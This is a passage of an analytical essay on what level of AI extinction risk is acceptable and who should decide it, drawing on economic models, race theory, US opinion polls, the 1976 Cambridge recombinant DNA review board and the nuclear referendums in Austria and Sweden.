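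Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The economy's growth of 30% a year makes this sacrifice less extreme, because people left with an eighth of their consumption would be back where they started in about seven years. The result supports heavy spending on safety if AI brings growth on that scale, but we can infer little from it about what people should give up if growth stays close to normal.

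The discount rate has an equally large effect. The planner that refuses a 0.3% risk of extinction today would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date counts for only 0.28% of the total. Anyone who thinks that people born in the twenty-third century matter as much as we do will reject this conclusion.

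### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates that very large risks can be worth taking, counting only people who are already alive. His earlier work stressed the future lives that extinction would prevent. He now compares people alive today to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

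His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

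These figures give the thousandth year of life the same value as the next one. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death, although his simple model values that gamble the same as declining it. A modest discount rate of 3% a year lowers the limit from 97% to roughly 44%, because a life expectancy of 40 years then counts as about 18 years and one of 1,400 years as about 33.

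Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Waiting a year is worthwhile if the reduction in AI risk is worth more than what people lose by continuing to die at today's rates. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year and there is no discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%, wherever it started. Falling to that level from 50% takes 9.4 years. Faster progress on safety would justify waiting for a much lower risk.

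Under the same formula, the best launch date depends on how many years a person has left. Someone with 60 years left would wait nearly 13 years and launch at a risk of 13%, while someone with ten years left would wait about four months and launch at 48%. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to benefit most from an early launch, and says that giving priority to the worst off would bring the date forward. He also worries that if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, they might keep postponing the launch. A wealthy founder in his seventies, however, would have a strong personal reason to hurry.

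In a more detailed version of the model, researchers learn most about safety just after they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then test the system itself. Bostrom therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says this isn't a policy recommendation. A government moratorium might last too long, or push the work into military programmes. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that a full judgement must include factors the paper leaves out.

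The largest of these is the loss of everyone who might live later. The economist Nicholas Decker leaves it out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he argues that extinction merely brings forward deaths that were already coming, so we should develop powerful AI even at a substantial risk. But murder also merely brings forward a death that was already coming. His better argument is that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Many people might, but he offers no evidence that everyone would, and the answer surely depends on the size of the risk.

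### Why the answers differ so much

The models' limits on acceptable risk range from almost nothing to 97%, mainly because the researchers disagree about what success would bring and how much it would be worth. They hardly disagree about how AI works. Jones accepts a 4.9% risk if AI only makes people richer and 29% if it also halves the death rate, while most of Bostrom's 97% comes from the hope of living for centuries. Whether superintelligence could make that possible is partly a factual question, but nobody has good evidence about it.

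The other assumptions are mostly value judgements. Economists estimate risk aversion from how people save, work and insure themselves, but a person's willingness to insure her house is weak evidence of what risk of extinction she would accept for everybody. Growiec and Prettner admit that applying the usual formula to existential risk goes beyond what economists have studied. Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's model with infinite income but no medical progress, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the planner stops discounting the future. If AI also halves the death rate, the effect reverses, and a planner who hardly discounts the future accepts risks above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too.

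An official who chose between logarithmic utility and a risk aversion of 2 would therefore be making a political decision of the kind Dahl thought no expert could settle, even if it appeared in a technical appendix. Moving from the first to the second lowers Jones's limit from 35% to 4.9%. A regulator that relies on such a model should publish these choices and let elected politicians or citizens make them. A direct vote would let the median voter set the limit without the mathematics, but people would still have to make the same judgements in their heads.

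Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or chief executives to make the decision in practice, and think such people have shown an unusually high tolerance for risk. In their model, replacing a planner whose risk aversion is 1.5 with one whose risk aversion is 1 raises the limit on acceptable risk from 0.28% to 45%. The size of that jump depends heavily on their choice of scale, but with Jones's numbers, too, the decision-maker's risk aversion can matter more than how fast the economy would grow.

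### Countries with more than their share of the benefits

A planner for the whole world counts every death and every benefit. Suppose a country has 4% of the world's people and would receive 24% of the benefits of an AI project. If this country counts only its own citizens and is risk-neutral, meaning it compares expected gains with expected losses, it gets 24% of the gains but suffers 4% of the deaths. It therefore breaks even at a risk 24/4 = 6 times as high as the world does. If the world as a whole should accept a risk of at most 1%, this country would accept nearly 6%.

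A country that ignores foreigners produces this result only if its share of the benefits is larger than its share of the world's people. A selfish country with 4% of the people and 4% of the benefits would stop where the world should, because it would ignore foreigners' gains as well as their deaths. If it had only 1% of the benefits, it would stop at a quarter of the world's limit. The problem arises when the countries that would benefit most also make the decision.

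The calculation is less convincing if the benefits are mainly money. The United States, which has about that share of the world's people, is already far richer than most countries. If AI multiplied everyone's income by the same factor, Americans would receive a large share of the dollars, but under Jones's model they should accept less risk than poorer people. The factor of six applies better to a government that wants power over its rivals or measures success by total output.

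The same is true of company executives. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who already consumes ten times the American average should refuse a 1.5% risk of death even in exchange for infinite wealth. So greed alone can't easily explain why a rich executive would knowingly accept a 10% risk. The executive could also be hoping to live much longer, wanting a place in history, or believing that a competitor will build the same thing anyway.

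### When each developer can act alone

People who are neither selfish nor reckless can also create too much risk. Suppose ten developers are each considering a step that is too dangerous. All of them want what is best for humanity, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the step safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) that at least one goes ahead. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

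Deciding whether to go ahead with a risky AI model resembles an auction for an oil field of uncertain value. The winning bidder is often the one who has overestimated the field's value most, and the developer who goes ahead is likely to be the one who has underestimated the danger most. Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that people in this position should be less willing to act on their own judgement when others with similar aims disagree. If nine competent rivals have declined to take a step, a developer that favours it has good evidence that its own judgement is mistaken.

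If the ten developers decided jointly and the step needed the support of at least six, the chance of wrongly taking it would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. Giving each developer a veto would reduce that chance further, but would also make it easier to block a safe step. If the step were safe and each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them would block it.

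These figures hold only if the developers make mistakes independently, as Condorcet's voters are assumed to. If all ten developers rely on one safety test that is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of disaster is about 10% whether one of them decides or six must agree. Voting among companies would then achieve little, and a different test of the model by someone outside the industry would be more useful.

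### Races

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, it assumes that developers care who goes first. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to the safety level it chose, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

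A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can narrowly overtake it by choosing safety slightly below *s* − 0.3. The rival's chance of a safe victory is then also slightly below *s* − 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival, so overtaking is better for the rival if *s* × *e* is greater than 0.3. To stay in front, the leader must therefore keep its safety no higher than 0.3/*e*.

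If the teams are bitter enemies, with *e* = 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If each regards the other's victory as half as good as its own, the chance falls to 40%. Once *e* is 0.3 or less, the leader has no need to reduce safety. A larger lead also lowers the risk, which supports Bostrom's view that the safest pause may be one in which the front-runner uses up its lead taking extra precautions. He adds that current leads last only a few months.

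Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. They also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows exactly how close its rival is can tell how much safety it must give up to win, and without that knowledge it might give up less. Their numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure enmity or safety on a scale from 0 to 1.

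More recently, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) examined the rivalry between the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a country that races could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which in the model means that *e* is close to 1. They don't think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race could prompt China to start racing too.

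Unlike the earlier race model, Rendall and colleagues' analysis of information includes the risk of war. They fear that two governments could each overestimate their own strength and go to war, because AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles. Openness about capabilities could therefore make conflict less likely while encouraging developers to cut corners. Sharing methods for making AI safe seems better than sharing news of who is ahead, provided the methods don't also make the AI more powerful.

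Rivals also change what counts as an acceptable risk. If a country refuses to build a system that carries a 5% risk of extinction, and a rival then builds one that carries 10%, the refusal has doubled the danger to the country's own citizens. Both governments could use this argument to justify systems that neither would accept if they could decide together, which is the main reason for seeking a treaty. But the argument depends on an accurate prediction of what the rival will do, and a government that wants to go ahead has a strong incentive to make that prediction too pessimistic.

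## Opinion surveys on AI risk and on who should decide

Pollsters can ask people how much risk they would accept, which economists have to assume. In September and October 2026, when rogue AI agents were in the news and industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, several polls asked Americans how much they fear an AI catastrophe, how fast they want AI to develop, and whom they want in charge. An answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to the others, because someone can fear extinction and still trust companies to prevent it, or want AI to slow down only because they might lose their job.

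### Fear of catastrophe

The share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity ranges from 17% to 73%, mostly because pollsters word the question differently. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a survey for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* covers a poll by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI regulation.

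| Poll | Respondents | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026** | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| **Politico, 13–15 September 2026 (Blaze Media)** | 2,064 US adults | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| **Data for Progress, October 2026 (Common Dreams)** | Over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio | AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival | 60–65%, depending on the state |
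| **ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH)** | US adults | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| **Politico, 13–15 September 2026 (Blaze Media)** | 2,064 US adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in 10,000 can still agree that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Calling the risk high is a stronger claim, but some people would call even a 2% chance high, so nobody can convert these answers into probabilities.

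In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 put the figure at 62%. If the two questions were similar, the share of people who hold this view hardly changed over three years of rapid progress in AI, perhaps because the view is so easy to agree with.

People also worry more about some other AI risks than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A limit that covered only AI acting on its own would therefore leave out human misuse, which concerns more people.

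Voters seem to consider AI more dangerous than AI researchers do. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 396 registered US voters and 118 AI researchers in October 2023. Each person rated the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers over the next decade or two, from lost privacy to extinction. Both groups thought existential dangers were less likely than economic or ethical ones, but worse if they happened. Voters rated the dangers as a whole as more likely and more harmful than researchers did, and gave existential dangers in particular a higher probability. If both groups tolerated the same level of risk, voters would stop AI development at a point where researchers would continue. The study doesn't establish which group is closer to the truth, since researchers may play down dangers they help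 to create and voters may overreact to vivid ones such as terrorism.

### How fast people want AI to develop

In most polls, half or more of Americans say AI is moving too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, released on 8 October, 64% said so, while 27% called the pace about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* describes an Economist/YouGov poll in which the figure was 71%. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure, half, from a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress in New York, commissioned that poll for his new organisation.

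People have many reasons to think AI is moving too fast. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told the AP that his main concern was losing his job, and he pictured self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*. Even if he wants AI to slow down, we can infer very little from that about what risk of extinction he would accept.

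The share of people who favor a halt depends on what other options a survey offers. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Politico's pollsters asked only whether to pause or continue AI development, and 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. Some of those 48% would probably have chosen to slow down if the poll had offered that option.

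Few polls mention the downsides of caution. Quinnipiac's did, and 86% still supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. So although rivalry can make almost any risk look acceptable to a government, it persuades only a minority of voters when the argument is put this way. They might answer differently if China were about to overtake the United States, or if they knew how long the delay would last.

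There is less support for a permanent ban. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found in June 2026 that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to either no regulation or a ban (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). A ban looks more popular when polls don't offer such a compromise. In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. It found that 58% opposed this and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over the AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

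### The Statement on Superintelligence

One proposal would give public opinion a formal role. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Public support would be required even if scientists agreed that the technology was safe, and the burden of proof would fall on the developers.

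The statement doesn't define "strong buy-in", so a government that wanted to proceed would choose the test that was easiest to pass. The test could be 51% of Americans in an opinion poll, two-thirds of voters in a referendum, or majorities in most of the world's countries.

In the same month, the Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read short descriptions of the terms. Only 5% wanted developers to build such systems as quickly as possible. The institute highlights that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe with people who would never accept it. For AI that only matches human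 experts, 17% would never allow it and 40% would halt it until it is proven safe.

We also can't infer an acceptable level of risk from the 64%, because "proven safe" can mean several things. Taken literally, it means no chance of catastrophe, a standard no powerful technology could meet. But nearly three-quarters of the same respondents wanted governments to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Drug regulators approve medicines that occasionally kill patients, so people who want AI regulated the same way would probably accept some risk, though perhaps not a risk to everyone at once.

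### Whom people want in charge

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters and researchers who should manage the majority of risks from advanced AI: the companies developing it, national governments, or "international treaties, intergovernmental organizations, and non-governmental organizations". More than half of both groups chose the international option. About 26% of voters and 15% of researchers chose companies, which leaves less than a quarter of voters who chose national governments.

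This is the closest any of these surveys comes to comparing national governments and companies with an international alternative, but it has several weaknesses. After weighting, the 396 voters provide about as much information as 141 randomly chosen ones, so the margin of error is around eight points. The international option's lead over companies is far too large to be a sampling accident, but a bare majority might be. The researchers were also a small, self-selected group, as only 118 of the 8,000 invited finished the survey. Everyone answered after rating 18 dangers, which could have made a global response seem more natural. The winning option also combines very different things, such as treaties between national governments and charities with no authority over anybody.

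Fox News offered different options in its December 2025 poll and got a very different result. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% of respondents chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry ranked first only because support for government was split among three options, which together drew 61%. The poll didn't offer an international body as an option, so it doesn't contradict Gruetzemacher and colleagues, but a reader who saw only the ranking would conclude that voters want companies to decide.

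The poll for Bores's organisation used a much simpler contrast. Gold reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Hardly anyone would choose the billionaires when the question is worded that way. The wording also leaves open how the public would decide, so people who agree might want a referendum, an act of Congress or a new regulator.

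In the Future of Life Institute's poll, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations to determine the course of advanced AI, with national government agencies very close behind. Around half chose some kind of scientific organisation, including independent ones. Dahl would have called this kind of rule by experts guardianship. Respondents may want people who understand the technology to judge how safe it is, and may not have considered that somebody must also decide how safe it needs to be.

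Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and doubt the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it.

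Even so, most people want the government to do more. In March 2026, 74% said it wasn't doing enough, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In a 2024 Pew survey cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 58% said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI and 21% said it had gone too far. Many people must therefore want more regulation from a government they expect to regulate badly. They may see it as the only body that can restrain the companies. Their answers are a better argument for independent standards, which 86% support, than for letting whichever party is in power decide the level of risk.

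All of these polls sampled Americans, except Gruetzemacher's study, which surveyed researchers. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries which powers they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, were therefore trusted less than the European Union. Pew's question covered AI regulation in general, and someone might trust the European Union to protect her privacy without wanting it to decide on a risk of extinction.

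### Experts on limits set by outsiders

Letting an outside body set the limit has fairly broad support among specialists. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to assess 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. Under one measure, a third party would set clear red lines for risk or for a model's capabilities, and crossing one would immediately halt development or deployment. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would effectively reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk, and 97% thought it technically feasible.

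Support for other measures was higher, at 70–91% for reporting safety incidents and 70–86% for risk assessments before release. The experts may have doubted that anyone could set the red lines well, or may have thought a halt too drastic for harms such as bias, where a regulator can order a fix.

The figures for red lines are probably too favourable, because they are based on the assumption that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would supervise them. These are the hardest parts in practice. Only six of the experts (7.9%) came from industry. The survey had no questions about extinction through loss of control or about who the third party should be. Its results support taking the decision away from the company whose model is under test, but they don't help to choose between a regulator, an international body and a panel of citizens.

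### Asking for an acceptable level

Pollsters seldom, if ever, ask the general public for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, but one survey of specialists has included such a question. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals, most of them with experience in government, between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, meaning at least ten million deaths, and 40% put the chance by 2050 at 5% or more. It also asked what level of risk they considered acceptable, and 61% of those who answered both questions rated the risk at or above their own acceptable level.

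This method avoids the dispute over whose estimate counts, because it compares each person's tolerance for risk with their own estimate of it. Most respondents whose careers were in security, and who might have been expected to favour competing with China, thought the risk had reached or passed their limit.

The 61% represents at most 68 people, and the press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), omits that the figure covers only people who answered both questions. The figure also counts people whose risk estimate equals their limit, which inflates it. Someone who answers 5% to both questions is included, even though a 5% risk is within their limit. Such ties are probably common, since people like round numbers.

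The press release describes the acceptable level as the threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. A respondent might accept more risk for a cure for cancer, or less for a faster chatbot. Ten million deaths would be about one in 800 people now alive, so someone could accept a 5% chance of that and, without contradiction, refuse a 0.01% chance of extinction.

Putting the same two questions to the public would be harder, because people give unstable answers about small probabilities. In June 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%, while an estimated 13% of the population would say exactly zero. An earlier survey by the same group offered verbal categories instead, and 66% called extinction from AI "not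 at all likely". If opinion did not change between the surveys and the questions were otherwise alike, at least 16% of people must consider a chance of 15% or more "not at all likely". It seems more plausible that many people had no number in mind until they were asked for one.

The answer format matters even more when people are asked what risk they would accept than when they are asked to estimate the risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of one percentage point. A voter who would accept a one in a million chance of extinction must choose 0% or 1%, and 1% is ten thousand times the risk she means. With enough such voters, the median could be either figure. A better survey would offer familiar comparisons, such as the yearly chance of dying in a road accident, and state the benefit, the period and the harm. Researchers could also repeat the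 question a month later to check whether people gave the same answer.

### Sponsors and contradictory answers

Campaigners paid for many of these surveys. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition and employs Uuk, published the 2025 poll and funded the survey of security professionals. Bores was already campaigning for the answer his poll would report. The headline *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) attributed that demand to him the day before Gold's article appeared.

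Sponsors seem to affect which questions are asked more than the direction of the results. Guardrails Action's finding that 60–65% see a possible threat to humanity is close to what Reuters found. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports that only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", in a December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress. That sounds worse than Quinnipiac's finding that 24% have at least some trust in the companies' leaders, but both polls find distrust by a wide margin. The AI Policy Institute also says that support for oversight persisted when it changed the wording. The polls are therefore decent evidence that Americans want binding safety rules, though the exact percentages are unreliable.

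People also give answers that are hard to reconcile. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. More than one respondent in ten must have held both views. The two aren't strictly contradictory, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still start a nuclear war. But it would be rash to base a risk limit on either answer without asking people what they had in mind.

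### How much voters care

A large majority in a poll may put little pressure on politicians. Voters in the poll for Bores's organisation ranked AI last of 13 issues. A senator who ignores the 86% who want independent standards may lose few votes if most of them choose a candidate on prices or health care. The Data for Progress poll suggests AI could still affect votes, since about three-quarters of voters in the three states said they would be less likely to support a candidate with money from AI companies' political committees. But in an election, unlike in a survey, the same voters have to weigh that money against everything else about the candidate.

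The low priority that voters give AI would matter less in a referendum on AI risk alone, but people who rank AI below a dozen other concerns are unlikely to study it much before they vote.

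## Votes and citizens' panels on dangerous technologies

People who answer polls about AI usually haven't studied it, and nobody has to act on their answers. But governments have occasionally let the public vote on a dangerous technology, or asked a group of residents to study one for months and recommend what to do.

### The Cambridge board

In the 1970s, biologists learned to move genes from one organism into another, usually a bacterium, using a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that an altered microbe would escape and spread disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, sorted experiments by the physical containment they needed, from P1 (the least strict) to P4. In 1976, Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in the crowded city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that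 the university announced the required public meeting in a newspaper's classified section, describing the project as a renovation without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper's cover story in June.

On 7 July 1976, after two packed hearings, the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written that year. The council also voted to create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Scheffler describes the moratorium as covering all recombinant DNA work, but the 1976 account is more specific.

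In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the panel's members. He had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists and few of them had an open mind. Instead he invited residents "from different walks of life", including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun from a Catholic hospital and two doctors. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They weren't a random sample. Scheffler describes one of them, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People, the left-wing scientists' group that had helped to raise the alarm.

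Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health within Cambridge. Members could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports. They later said that "philosophical issues", such as whether people should alter genes at all, were beyond their charge. The question also excluded harm to people elsewhere. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's committee on biohazards, had asked "Why talk just about Cambridge?", since an escaped organism could spread anywhere.

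The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Its members met twice a week for four months and questioned both sides much as a jury would. By Scheffler's account, they wanted proof that the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". No laboratory could literally meet that standard, so the board must have accepted some risk when it unanimously recommended, in January 1977, letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH's rules and some stricter ones of its own. It never specified in numbers how much risk it would accept.

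The council adopted almost all of the recommendations by 9–0 on 7 February. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use weakened organisms that were very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. It banned experiments that the NIH considered too hazardous for P3 containment with such organisms. Universities had to train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics, check whether any were living in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee needed a member from the community, and a new city committee would inspect the laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. The Harvard Crimson reported that Vellucci, who had fought for a complete ban, also voted for the ordinance.

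George Wald, a Harvard biologist, said the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself", according to The Harvard Crimson, and Matthew Meselson, who opposed him in the dispute, was also impressed. The episode is good evidence that lay people can follow a technical argument and turn it into workable rules, but weaker evidence that they judged the risk well. The feared epidemics never came, so almost any decision to proceed would have looked wise afterwards. The board also reached much the same conclusion as the NIH, so a sceptic could say the residents mostly approved what experts had already written.

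Lay control did not drive the research away, as many scientists had feared it would. The council called the board back in 1980 to study commercial manufacture (McKibben 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had passed their own rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that the companies came to prefer towns with settled rules, because investors could tell what the public would allow.

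The members could take four months partly because the council had already halted the riskier work. Without a similar halt, a panel that spent four months reviewing a frontier AI model might finish after the company had released it and started training the next one.

### Two nuclear referendums

Unlike the Cambridge board, which could write its own conditions, voters in a referendum can only choose from the options on the ballot. On 5 November 1978, Austria held a referendum on a law, already passed by parliament, that would have allowed a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, to open. Voters rejected the law by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million, and the plant did not open.

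Many of those votes may have had little to do with the reactor. Before the referendum, the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, hinted that he might resign if he lost. That gave opposition supporters a reason to vote no even if they favoured nuclear power. The margin was so small that their votes could easily have decided the result. Kreisky stayed in office anyway, and his party won an absolute majority the next year.

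The ballot concerned only the Zwentendorf plant, which never produced any nuclear power. But parliament took the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general, banning nuclear power stations in December 1978 and adding a ban to the constitution in 1999.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Voters had three options, called lines, all of which promised to end nuclear power eventually.

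| Option | Main supporters | Policy | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Line 1** | Moderates | Use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out gradually | 18.9% |
| **Line 2** | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, with energy saving and more public ownership of power plants | 39.1% |
| **Line 3** | Centre Party and Communists | Build no more and close the six working reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

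The other 3.3% left their ballots blank. Lines 1 and 2 hardly differed on nuclear power and were separate mainly because the Moderates, a conservative party, would not campaign for public ownership. Supporters of nuclear power could say that 58% had voted to let 12 reactors run, while opponents could say that nearly everyone had voted to phase them out. Nobody can tell how many Swedes wanted to keep nuclear power permanently, because the ballot did not include that option. A referendum on AI could offer limits on existential risk of 0.1%, 1% and 5% but no ban, and its sponsors could announce that almost everyone had voted to proceed.

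The Swedish referendum was advisory. Parliament responded by setting 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, but ten were still running that year, and parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. It has since removed the cap on the number of reactors. Both countries used referendums to settle an argument about risk. Austria's politicians later made the result stricter, while Sweden's gradually abandoned it. Neither ballot mentioned the probability of an accident, so the results don't show how much risk voters would accept.

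### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have consulted the public several times since 2023 but have rarely promised to do what it recommends. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale called the Democracy Levels for how much power an authority hands over. Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a dangerous model:

- **L0:** The company decides alone.
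- **L1:** It asks a citizens' panel for advice and uses that advice as it likes.
- **L2:** The panel writes a rule that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand.
- **L3:** The panel's decision is binding, provided it is feasible and within the panel's remit.
- **L4:** A binding process starts automatically, for example whenever a model reaches a capability threshold.
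- **L5:** Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

The best-known consultation is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to guide technology. About 1,000 Americans suggested principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. Anthropic edited the results and used them to train a research model, and later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues grade the exercise as arguably L1. It could have been L2 if Anthropic had set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's principles.

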